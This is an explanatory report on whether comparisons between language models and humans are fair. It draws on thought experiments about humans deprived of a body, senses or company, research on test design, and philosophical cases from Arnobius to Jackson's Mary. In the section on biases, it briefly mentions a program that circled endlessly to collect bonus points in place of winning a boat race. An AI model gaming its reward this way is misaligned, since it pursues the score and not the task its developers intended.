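# Comparing how AI and humans learn: the thought experiment of a human without a body, senses or company

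## The argument and its two opposite conclusions

People have judged machines by comparing them with humans since the first electronic computers. Today the machine is usually a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The human is usually an ordinary adult or child. If the model does worse on a test of reasoning or common sense, people tend to conclude that it understands less or learns worse.

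One reply is a thought experiment about how a human who grew up without a body, without senses or without company would do on the same test. The real human had all three, while the model had none of them but had far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Versions differ in what they take away, so "the deprived human" here means the imagined person in any of them. Some people use the thought experiment to defend language models, and others use it to play down what the models have achieved.

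### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which in English average about three quarters of a word. Its training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, on a huge body of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls toward 0. The procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to make the penalty slightly smaller, then repeats the process on more text.

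The range of what models learn from this narrow task surprised even their developers. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains it as indirect learning. Working out what a character in a story wants, and which events the character knows about, helps predict what the character will say next. A network that gets better at prediction therefore tends to pick up some skill at tracking goals and beliefs, although training doesn't reward that skill directly.

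A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, notes that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn from their enormous training text that an answer should follow a question. Given an instruction, such a model might reword it instead of following it. Post-training, the later stages of training, addresses this. Developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. They also collect human ratings of the model's answers, train another network to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as a reward. Newer models also practise on problems whose answers a program can check. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed, though a model can still pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt,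 which researchers call in-context learning.

### Embodiment and grounding

A text-only model learned only from text, while a multimodal model also learned from images, sound or video. Neither has embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the world, and learning through it. *Position*, by Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, calls for AI research to turn towards embodied systems and lists perception, action, memory and learning as their essential components. A model trained on video still does not meet all of these requirements, because nothing it does changes what it sees next.

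Grounding is the connection between a symbol or inner state and the thing in the world it is about. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI*, the journalist John Last explains groundedness as experience of the real thing a symbol refers to, which a text-only model lacks by definition. Under the broader definition, it is an open question whether such a model has grounding, since other people's words might connect it to the world. In *Language Writ Large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2024) allows for grounding through words but calls it parasitic on direct grounding through the senses and movement, because definitions lead only to more definitions unless some words connect to things the learner has seen or handled.

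The roboticist Rodney Brooks illustrates the gap with ChatGPT's answer to a question about the artist Ai Weiwei, written in what Chinese readers told him was perfectly good Chinese. ChatGPT had never heard Chinese spoken, and it had never seen the shape of a Chinese character, because its training data represented each one as an integer.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. A difference in results shows a difference in ability only if the learners had comparable conditions.
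2. Humans learn with a body, senses and other people, and a text-only model has none of these.
3. The model has had far more text than any human.
4. So a fair comparison needs a deprived human, or a machine given human conditions.
5. A human so deprived would show little of the competence that people credit to humans.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps. If the learner and its circumstances both vary, an observer cannot tell from the result which of them made the difference. The solution is to keep the circumstances the same.

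Premise 2 is strongest on the body. A page from the US Computing Research Association (CRA) gives the example of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. The answer depends a good deal on whether one has seen, held or squished them. The premise is weaker on "other people". People wrote the text and rate the answers in post-training, so a model does get a limited kind of company. Popescu-Belis nevertheless sees a radical difference, since a child learns through constant exchanges with other speakers while the model responds to an artificial reward.

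Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 if it refers only to words. Popescu-Belis compares the few thousand words a day that a young child hears with training data the size of the largest public libraries. Whether the model also had more data overall is a separate question, because a child takes in a great deal that is not words.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 is a prediction about a person it would be unethical to raise, and its plausibility depends on the details. An infant alone with a screen of text would have no way of learning to read it. An adult who entered the same room could read the text, but would bring decades of bodily and social life, so the test would no longer be of a deprived human. It is also not obvious that thought needs senses. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), takes seriously the possibility of a "pure thinker" that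 has none.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no canonical source. It appears in comment threads, forum posts, talks and magazine essays, and each writer removes something different from the human. One of the shortest versions is a reader's comment on the newsletter of The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The reader imagines "a human in a sealed and noise insulated black box" who receives only "black and white text on a screen", and suggests that this person represents roughly the upper limit for current language models. The reader asks how richly someone in that box could engage with the world outside.

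The ceiling does not follow from the picture of a person in a box. That person can get through one lifetime's reading at most, while the model's training covered many lifetimes' worth, so the model might well overtake the person on anything that text can teach. The comparison sets a limit only on things that text cannot teach. The comment assumes that this limit comes early, which is the point in dispute.

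Last's essay compares language models with Victor of Aveyron, a boy who came out of the French woods around 1800 without speech. It contrasts a mind without language with "language, without a mind". Victor's case is similar to the thought experiment but not quite the same, because he had a body and senses but lacked company and language.

The idea of fair conditions is much older than language models. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early electronic computer, the mathematician Alan Turing asked for "fair play" for machines in tests of their I.Q. He argued that people forgive a mathematician's blunders but would probably not forgive a machine's. He also pointed out that a mathematician has had extensive training, which he compared to putting instruction tables (programs) into a machine, so one should not expect a machine to build up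 very many of these tables on its own. He proposed giving the machine contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards. His argument applies premise 1 to learning, and his proposal is one of the two options in step 4, giving a machine something like a human education.

The lecture does not discuss a deprived human, and Turing does not seem to have considered a body important to that education. He guessed that the human brain stores about ten thousand million binary digits and probably uses most of them for visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" purposes. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he rejected building a complete artificial body as too slow and impractical, and proposed investigating a "brain" with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026, *Turing's First Imitation Game*). In the test he described in *Computing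 Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the judge and the contestants exchange only text, so a machine's physical disabilities cannot count against it. Someone who thinks understanding requires a body would say that this settles the question in the machine's favour before the game starts.

### Defending the machine

The defence is a response to writers who attribute the limits of AI to its lack of a body. Benjamin Spiegel makes that argument in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. Spiegel argues that joining text, images and other kinds of data in one enormous network will not, in the near term, produce a human-level system that can reason about movement, plan motion and coordinate with others. He thinks researchers should instead treat embodiment and interaction with the environment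 as primary. In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports that a team of neuroscientists also wants the next generation of AI to have a sense of "embodiment", to improve its reasoning and make it safer.

The defender replies by comparing the model to the deprived human. A text-only model may give a poor answer about oranges and baseballs, but so would a person who had never seen or held anything, and nobody would conclude that human brains cannot understand oranges. The model's failure on questions that depend on bodily experience therefore doesn't prove that it cannot understand.

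Other writers go further. The forum post *ChatGPT understands language* argues that people are prejudiced against learning from exposure to language alone, which it calls "rather unfair". It also argues that whoever has a detailed model of something, and can use it to solve difficult problems about that thing, usually understands it to some degree. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, is more guarded. It grants that no language model could by itself understand instructions in the sense of carrying them out in the world, but holds that a model could in principle acquire a mastery of language similar to a human speaker's.

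How much the deprived human adds to the argument depends on whether "ability" in premise 1 means the capacity to learn something or what the learner can do now. Someone who grew up in a desert may be fully capable of learning to swim but still unable to swim. Similarly, a model's gaps don't count against it as a learner if its learning conditions were unequal, but it still has those gaps. If a critic says that today's text-only models do not know what an orange feels like, the models' deprived conditions explain that lack but do not rebut the claim.

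Spiegel could even welcome the defence, because if missing experience explains the failures, then the next system needs experience, as Spiegel recommends. The defence has more force against the stronger thesis that a neural network could never understand such things, whatever its history. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, draws a similar limit from Turing's lecture, arguing that calling a standard of judgment unfair does not imply that the machines it disadvantages can think.

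### Discounting the machine

People who think that language models get too much credit also use the same premises. They object to inferring from a model's success that it resembles a human learner in some way. Lupyan et al. (2026) make a careful claim of this kind in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* They argue that languages hold abstractions that many generations of speakers have built up, so a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language, "whether biological or artificial", learns a compressed model of the world and recovers many of the concepts and causal relations that support human thought. They count the success of large language models as striking evidence that language may be a key ingredient of human-like intelligence.

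The discounting reply starts from premise 3. The networks had far more language than any child gets, so their success shows what a learner can do with that much text but does not settle what a child does with a few thousand words a day. Premise 5 adds to the doubt. If a human with only language would show little competence, then language cannot be doing for humans what it does for the networks, and the two must reach similar results in different ways.

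Popescu-Belis reaches a conclusion of this type, that language models are for now "a poor model of the human language function". Besides the word count, the reasons include the energy needed for training, which takes gigawatt-hours while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day, and the lack of any close analogy between the network's design and the brain's. Popescu-Belis still allows that the machines may understand language "in their own ways". Doubts about whether a model learns *as humans do* do not settle whether it understands.

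The number of words a network needs does not weaken the part of Lupyan et al.'s thesis that concerns what language contains. If a network can recover the structure of the world from text at all, then that structure was in the text. The number does weaken the further step from networks to people, because a child may never hear enough language to extract the same things in the same way, and may learn them by looking and touching instead.

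In these modest forms, the defence and the discount are compatible. A person can accept both that a model's failures prove little about what it could understand and that its successes prove little about whether it learns like a human. The two positions conflict when defenders go on to say that the model does understand, or discounters that it does not, and neither claim follows from the five steps. In practice, people tend to use half of the argument. Defenders emphasise the model's lack of a body and overlook the vast amount of text it learned from, while detractors do the reverse. Anyone who excuses a model's failures because its conditions were unlike a human's has to apply the same rule to its successes.

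This report tests premise 1 under "What makes a comparison between a human and a machine fair", premise 3 under "How much data humans and language models learn from", and premise 5 under "Imagined humans without senses or company" and "Real cases of deprivation". The experiments under "Giving machines a child's or a newborn animal's input" test the remedy in step 4, and "Whether a learner without a body can understand" discusses how much the lack in premise 2 matters.

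## What makes a comparison between a human and a machine fair

Whether premise 1, the demand for comparable conditions, is true depends on what one wants to find out, because "who is better?" runs three questions together:

1. What can each of them do now?
2. How efficiently does each of them learn?
3. Do they do the task in the same way?

Comparing what a human and a machine can do now doesn't require them to have similar learning histories. A publisher choosing between a human translator and a language model can give both the same chapter and compare the translations, even though the model has read far more. The publisher only has to make the test itself fair, for instance by telling both who the readers will be.

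Learning efficiency is how much skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience, so a comparison has to match the experience or at least count it. For example, Buckner (2021) recounts in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that the networks of the Go program AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and played more than 100 million against versions of themselves. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, could not have played more than 50,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo was the stronger player, but on these counts Lee had learned far more from each game.

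*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which has similar errors and is unsure about similar things. A pocket calculator is at least human-level at long division but not at all human-like.

Before attributing a difference between two learners to the kind of learner each is, an observer has to rule out a difference in experience. The psychologist Chaz Firestone describes an example from computer vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Many image-recognition networks classified a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, while people saw a cat. Some researchers took this to be a crucial divergence between artificial and biological vision, but the networks relied on texture because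 it was enough to identify objects in their training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, the networks began to rely on shape.

Premise 1 therefore holds for comparisons of learning efficiency, and for claims that a difference in method comes from the kind of learner. For comparisons of current ability, it holds only in a weaker form, where "conditions" means test conditions.

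### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. In Firestone's examples, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses may just have run out of memory, but an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

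Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, since it is disputed whether machines know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats does well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics does badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models almost always look for the first kind of error and hardly ever for the second.

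Psychologists who study infants and animals have had to look out for tests that hide what their subjects know. Infants stare for longer at an object that appears to float in mid-air, as if surprised, which suggests they know that unsupported things fall. Yet they drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity. Their natural behaviour is a poor test of what they know because it depends on motor control.

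A comparison is "species-fair" if success or failure does not depend on such limits. In the mirror test for self-recognition, for example, an experimenter marks an animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care. A fairer version would first check that the animal removes such marks when it can see them directly.

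Firestone proposes three ways to make tests of machines fairer, and each has already changed how researchers interpret some difference between humans and machines:

- Put human limits on the machine. Engineers can alter an image too slightly for people to notice and still make a network mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues made networks look through a model of the human retina. The alterations that still fooled the networks then made a cat look doglike to people too, at least in brief glimpses.
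- Put machine limits on people. One network labelled an abstract pattern a crossword puzzle, which looks absurd until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture collapses below a certain patch size, while networks seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches using human results. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using a network's results, its accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

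The thought experiment of the deprived human also puts a machine's limits on a person, but for a whole childhood. Zhou and Firestone limited people only for the length of a test, which anyone can do.

### Nested grammar

The experiments below used language models from about 2019 to 2024, which were much weaker than today's. These experiments are useful evidence about how to test, but they don't show what current models can or cannot do.

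Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, studied sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where one subject and its verb ("man" and "holds") sit between another subject and its verb ("keys" and "are"). They gave a model the sentence up to a verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct and incorrect forms of that verb. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

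The models included four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", they made almost no errors on the inner verb. With it, they did worse than chance when a singular subject stood between plural nouns. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", for example, they tended to prefer "hold". People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' handling of grammar was brittle compared with that of humans.

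According to Millière and Rathkopf, the researcher Andrew Lampinen then found that the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. So he put a few examples of the task into the models' prompt. With that help, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the humans had seen. According to Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, Lampinen also went back to the human data and found that even trained people started out near chance on the hard structures.

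The models probably had most of the grammatical skill before they saw the examples. Models can learn from their prompts, but a few sentences are very little from which to learn how English verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. The human participants also practised, and nobody thinks the practice taught them English. Lampinen's result does not address how efficiently the models learned, since they had read far more English than the people they beat.

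### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

In psychology, an auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems, for example, adds a demand for reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined how such demands affect language models.

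One of their tests used pairs of sentences like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A researcher can ask the model which sentence is more grammatical and tell it to respond with 1 or 2. To answer correctly, the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and report the result in the requested format. The researcher can instead compute the probability the model gives to each sentence and count a success if the grammatical one is more probable. This requires only what the model does throughout pretraining.

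Hu and Frank called the difference between the results of two such methods the demand gap. Where they scored answers as right or wrong, they measured it in log odds:

gap = log(*p*ₗ / (1 − *p*ₗ)) − log(*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ))

Here *p*ₗ is the model's accuracy under the low-demand method and *p*ₕ its accuracy under the high-demand method. If these were 90% and 60%, the gap would be about 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.

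Developmental psychologists have found that extra demands hurt young children more than older ones, so such demands might also hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. If small models simply lacked an ability, they should do equally badly under the high-demand and low-demand methods. Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. In tests of grammar, word prediction and analogy, the gap between the two methods shrank as models grew. In a fourth test, of problems with a tempting wrong answer, the trend was not statistically reliable. In one family of models, the gap changed little with size on some tests. The researchers also ran two of the tests on a single model at different points in its training, and the low-demand method revealed its abilities earlier.

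Several of the models did little better than chance when asked about grammar directly, so a researcher who only asked would have concluded that they knew no grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already warned against treating such failures as conclusive. They also noted that measuring probabilities is becoming harder in practice, because companies increasingly offer models without full access to them.

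Reading probabilities does not guarantee a fair test, however. Lakretz and colleagues had used that method, and their models still failed on the nested sentences. Those models seem to have lacked information about what kind of text to expect, which Lampinen's examples supplied.

### The dispute over letter strings

In other cases, researchers disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. A letter-string problem shows one string changing into another and asks for the same change to a different string. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the average student.

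The ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training text, which could give the models an advantage. The tests in *Response* (2023) therefore used an invented alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used alphabets in a shuffled order. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost much of their accuracy, while people continued to do well. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less robust and less general than people's.

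In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it reached a roughly human level. Without code, it did about as badly as the critics had found.

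Both sides accept these scores but disagree about whether counting along an unfamiliar alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or merely something this particular test requires. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the reply. They note that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but find it easier because they can look back at the alphabet on the page. A critic could answer that anyone with a general grasp of "next letter" should be able to step along a new alphabet unaided. Lewis and Mitchell had tested part of this by asking for the letter just before or after a given one in the shuffled order. A model that passes that check and still fails the analogies can read the alphabet, but its trouble could be with either counting or analogy.

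The experiment with code weakens the suspicion that GPT-4 was only repeating memorized answers, since knowing the familiar alphabet would not help with a shuffled one. Strictly, though, it measures GPT-4 together with a code interpreter, just as a long division score may measure a person together with pencil and paper. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) still lists as an open question whether strong results on such tasks reflect relational reasoning or learned statistical patterns.

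### Biases in both directions

AI researchers have worried most about anthropomorphism, the bias of crediting a machine with human qualities on too little evidence. The philosopher Buckner describes an opposite bias, anthropofabulation, in which people judge animals or machines against an inflated picture of humans. For example, experimenters have compared children tested in the lap of a familiar caregiver with chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas. Buckner suggests they overlooked the difference because they assumed that human abilities don't depend on such support.

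Critics often cite a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled endlessly to collect bonus points. Buckner compares it to players of the video game Fallout 4 who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players can't understand games. Buckner also thinks that people undercount human practice. An infant's ten minutes with a new toy may be closer to tens of thousands of examples than to one, because the infant sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays the experience during sleep.

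Buckner's article leaves language aside, but human performance is overestimated on language tests too. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine widely used AI tests of common sense, including social and moral judgment. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model with a perfect score on that test would answer quite differently from most people.

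Human scores also depend on who takes the test and why. The average scores in *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, reflect how paid internet workers typically perform at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers or a broader sample of people might have changed those scores.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two further biases against machines, one of which is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability. Besides the demands of the task, they list two things that can hide an ability. The first is a limit on computation. Models often fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need paper for a sum. The second is interference inside the network. Small networks that learn a form of addition can contain a general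 method for it but still get new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model's successful solution lacks generality if it works differently from the human one. Suppose a network learns an algorithm for addition that works on any numbers but is not the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf would judge the network by how general and flexible its method is, so they would call it competent. They would not call a network competent if it only looked up memorised sums, because it could not handle a new one.

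### Humans as the yardstick

One could argue that measuring language models by human standards is reasonable rather than biased, because human cognition is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf reply that it depends on how researchers use those standards. Researchers have to begin with human abilities to have some idea of what to look for, but they should treat those abilities as a starting point for the search, not as conditions that any thinking system must meet. If the definition of an ability includes facts about how brains physically work, a computer lacks that ability by definition and experiments become irrelevant.

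The reply is convincing about what a model can do. It is less convincing about whether a model works in the same way as a person, because that question makes the human the standard. It is chauvinism to conclude that a model cannot add because it adds differently from people, but not to report the difference.

Buckner also warns that words such as "genuine" and "real" let critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. One group of critics held that deep neural networks do not really learn, because a real learner can demonstrate what it has learned using formal definitions. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

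### When a failure should count

The fairness principle is easy to abuse. If a model's defenders can blame every failure on unfair conditions, no result can count against the model. A poor upbringing is an especially flexible excuse, because text-only models have no body or childhood, and defenders can find a way to link almost any mistake to that.

Psychologists have faced this problem with animals, and Firestone uses one case to show that a fair test can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. So researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Since his vocal tract could not explain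 this failure, it was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

Firestone reaches a similar conclusion about a type of image-recognition network. Kim and colleagues trained nine such networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone argues that an unfair comparison does not explain the gap. Limits on human eyesight could not produce a gap in the humans' favour, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. The result covers only those networks, and a different design might do better.

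A claim that a model has an ability is unfalsifiable unless its defender commits to predictions. A defender who says that a test hides an ability the model already has should name the obstacle and predict that removing it will restore the performance, with no change to the model's weights. Lampinen's examples and GPT-4's code both passed this kind of test. Hu and Frank's prediction was riskier because the pattern it specified, a gap that shrinks as models get stronger, could easily have failed to appear.

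The help must also not do the job itself. One check is to give the same help to a system that everyone agrees lacks the ability and see whether it succeeds too. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability from machine learning, which has a similar purpose. A model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. The definition is of little use unless researchers decide which conditions are appropriate before they see the results.

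If a learner fails because of a poor upbringing, the ability is missing rather than hidden, as with the desert-dweller who can't swim. This excuse therefore needs a different prediction, that the same kind of learner would acquire the ability if it had the missing experience. The networks that switched from texture to shape passed a test of this kind. Child-scale models, which learn from about as much language as a child receives, allow a related test.

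If the lack of a body is what holds existing text-only models back, they should fail mostly on things that people rarely put into words, such as how an orange feels in the hand, and less often on things that books explain thoroughly. A missing body doesn't explain why a model keeps failing at something that thousands of books teach well. And if a machine that had seen, handled and talked about oranges for years still made the same mistakes about them, lack of experience would no longer explain those mistakes, and the machine's defenders would be in the position that Nim's teachers reached.

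## Imagined humans without senses or company

If premise 5 is true, a deprived human would show little of the competence people credit humans with. Philosophers have imagined such people for about 1,700 years, mostly to argue about whether knowledge is inborn or whether the mind is separate from the body. Each philosopher deprived the imagined person of different things, and their conclusions depend heavily on what the person still had.

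### Arnobius's child in a silent chamber

Arnobius gives an early, detailed example in *The Seven Books of Arnobius Against the Heathen*. He was a North African convert to Christianity who wrote between about 297 and 310, according to Early Christian Writings' *Arnobius of Sicca*. He wanted to refute the belief that human souls are divine and enter the body already full of knowledge.

Arnobius asks the reader to picture an underground room that is never too hot or too cold. No voice, animal cry or thunder reaches it, and an artificial light imitates the sun. He places a newborn in the room, "one of the race of Plato" or someone equally gifted. A nurse feeds the child without ever speaking, and she comes naked, presumably so that he never sees clothes. His food is always the same, and he drinks only water. The child keeps his body and all his senses, but he has very little to perceive, no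 language, and no company except the nurse.

At forty the man comes before an assembly. Arnobius predicts that he could not say who he was or where he came from, and would stand there "with less wit and sense than any beast, block, stone". He would walk into a fire without fear, and see the shape of a ploughshare or a needle without knowing what it was for.

Arnobius's choice of a gifted child is clever, because a critic could blame a dull child's failure on a lack of talent. He keeps the talent and changes only the upbringing, which is the method recommended in premise 1.

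His last test is a reply to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates leads an uneducated slave to solve a geometry problem by asking him questions. Plato took this as evidence that learning is remembering what the soul already knew. Arnobius answers that the slave used numbers every day. He tells Plato to question the man from the chamber instead, and to ask him nothing harder than what twice two is. Arnobius says this man would not even know whether anyone was talking to him.

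That detail spoils the test, because someone who does not know what speech is cannot answer a spoken question about twice two, whatever he knows about numbers. A Platonist could add that the man needs reminding, as the slave did. The case is a good argument that nobody is born with knowledge ready for use. It gives little evidence of how quickly the man could learn once he had company, and Arnobius only predicted the outcome.

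### Avicenna's floating man

The Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna, or Ibn Sina, imagined a man with a mature mind who cannot currently use his senses. Two short passages from about 1027 in Avicenna's *Selections on the Floating Man* describe a human created all at once, who sees and hears nothing and whose limbs are spread apart so that they do not touch. Almotahari's *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation* reproduces a fuller translation, in which the man is also fully developed and floats in a void, so that he does not even feel the air.

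Avicenna says that this man would affirm that he exists without affirming that he has limbs, a heart or a brain. He concludes that the man's self is not his body, because what the man affirms must differ from what he does not affirm.

The usual objection is that people can affirm a thing under one description but not another. In Almotahari's example, Frederica believes that Lady Gaga is a celebrity and that her neighbour Stefani Germanotta is not, not realising they are the same person. Likewise, the floating man's self might be his body without his knowing it. Almotahari replies that Avicenna relies on expressions that seem to work differently from "believes that", and that if the argument fails, it fails for a more interesting reason.

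For premise 5, it matters less whether the self is the body than whether the man could think at all. Avicenna assumes that he could, since he imagines him created fully formed. The man also has working eyes and limbs that could feel, as Chalmers points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, so the case can show at most that thinking does not depend on using the senses at that moment. A similar modern thought experiment by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe has the same limit. She imagined herself numbed and floating in a tank of tepid water, and noted that she would not have lost what she meant by "I". But she would have entered the tank as an adult who already spoke English.

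### Condillac's statue

In his *Treatise on Sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a statue with no senses and gave it one sense at a time. The statue is organised inside like a human, but its mind has never had an idea, and its marble covering blocks each sense until Condillac opens it. He begins with smell, which he thought contributes least to human knowledge, and holds a rose to the statue's nose. The statue has no idea of a rose or a nose, and as far as it can tell, it is the smell.

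When another smell replaces the rose, a trace of the first remains, which is memory. Attending to both smells is comparison, noticing that they differ is judgment, and wanting the pleasanter one back is desire. Condillac concluded that every mental operation is sensation in a changed form, and that a single sense is enough to produce all of them. Smell cannot provide the idea of an outside world, however. The statue gets that idea from touch, by finding that it feels both sides of the contact when it touches its own body but only one side when it touches anything else.

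*Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023) lists Condillac with Diderot under "sensism", the view that there is no cognition without sensation. On this view, Condillac's imagined statue would have no thoughts if all its senses were closed. But he held that smell alone could give it memory, judgment and desire, so a learner could gain a lot from one narrow channel to the world. Condillac made up the statue's reactions, though, so they are not evidence that two smells could add up to a judgment.

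### Unger's ready-made mind

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Unger published *On Experience and the Development of the Understanding*, about whether understanding has to come from experience. Chalmers describes a case in Unger's style, in which an adult has lost every sense but can still think, and a being exactly like this adult on the inside comes into existence. The being has no past and has never sensed anything, but it has everything inside it that the adult's past would have left there.

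If the being can think, thought requires only the state that experience normally produces, not the experience itself. Some philosophers deny that the being can think. Ruth Garrett Millikan's *On Swampkinds* discusses a similar creature, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact double of a person that forms by accident in a swamp. Davidson objected that Swampman had never learned about the world, while Millikan was more concerned that he had no evolutionary history. She had argued in 1984 that such a being would have no ideas, beliefs or hopes, because what a mental state is about depends on how it came to exist.

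If Millikan is right, we cannot tell from a mind's present abilities alone whether it thinks. Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history, since training shaped its weights step by step. Someone who holds Millikan's view would still have to decide whether that is the right kind of history.

### Jackson's Mary

Mary, whom the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982, is deprived of the least. She lives from birth in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, but he later gave up this view.

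Many philosophers draw a more modest lesson from Mary. Concept empiricism is the view that people get their concepts from experience. Few philosophers in recent decades have held this view about all concepts, according to *Thought and Experience*, a text from Umeå University, but even critics often accept it for concepts of sensory qualities such as red and pain. Kant, for example, accepted it for these concepts but denied that the concepts of cause and substance come from experience.

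Mary has all the evidence about red that can be put in print, but she lacks the experience from which people usually form the idea of red. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes between experience that supports a claim someone already understands and experience that supplies the material from which someone first forms an idea. David Hume's example of a person blind from birth concerns the forming of ideas.

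### What each case leaves in place

| Case | Body | Senses | Company | Language | Innate or given knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnobius's child | Yes | All, with little to perceive | A silent nurse | None | None, according to Arnobius |
| Avicenna's floating man | Yes, but he cannot feel it | All, unused | None | Not mentioned | A mature mind |
| Condillac's statue | Yes, under marble | Opened one at a time | None | None | None |
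| Unger's being | Not essential | None, ever | None, ever | Ready-made | Whatever an adult's past leaves behind |
| Jackson's Mary | Yes | All, but no colours to see | Through books and television | Yes | An ordinary human's |
| Text-only model, for comparison | None | None, unless text counts | Through text and ratings | Yes | None, beyond the network's design |

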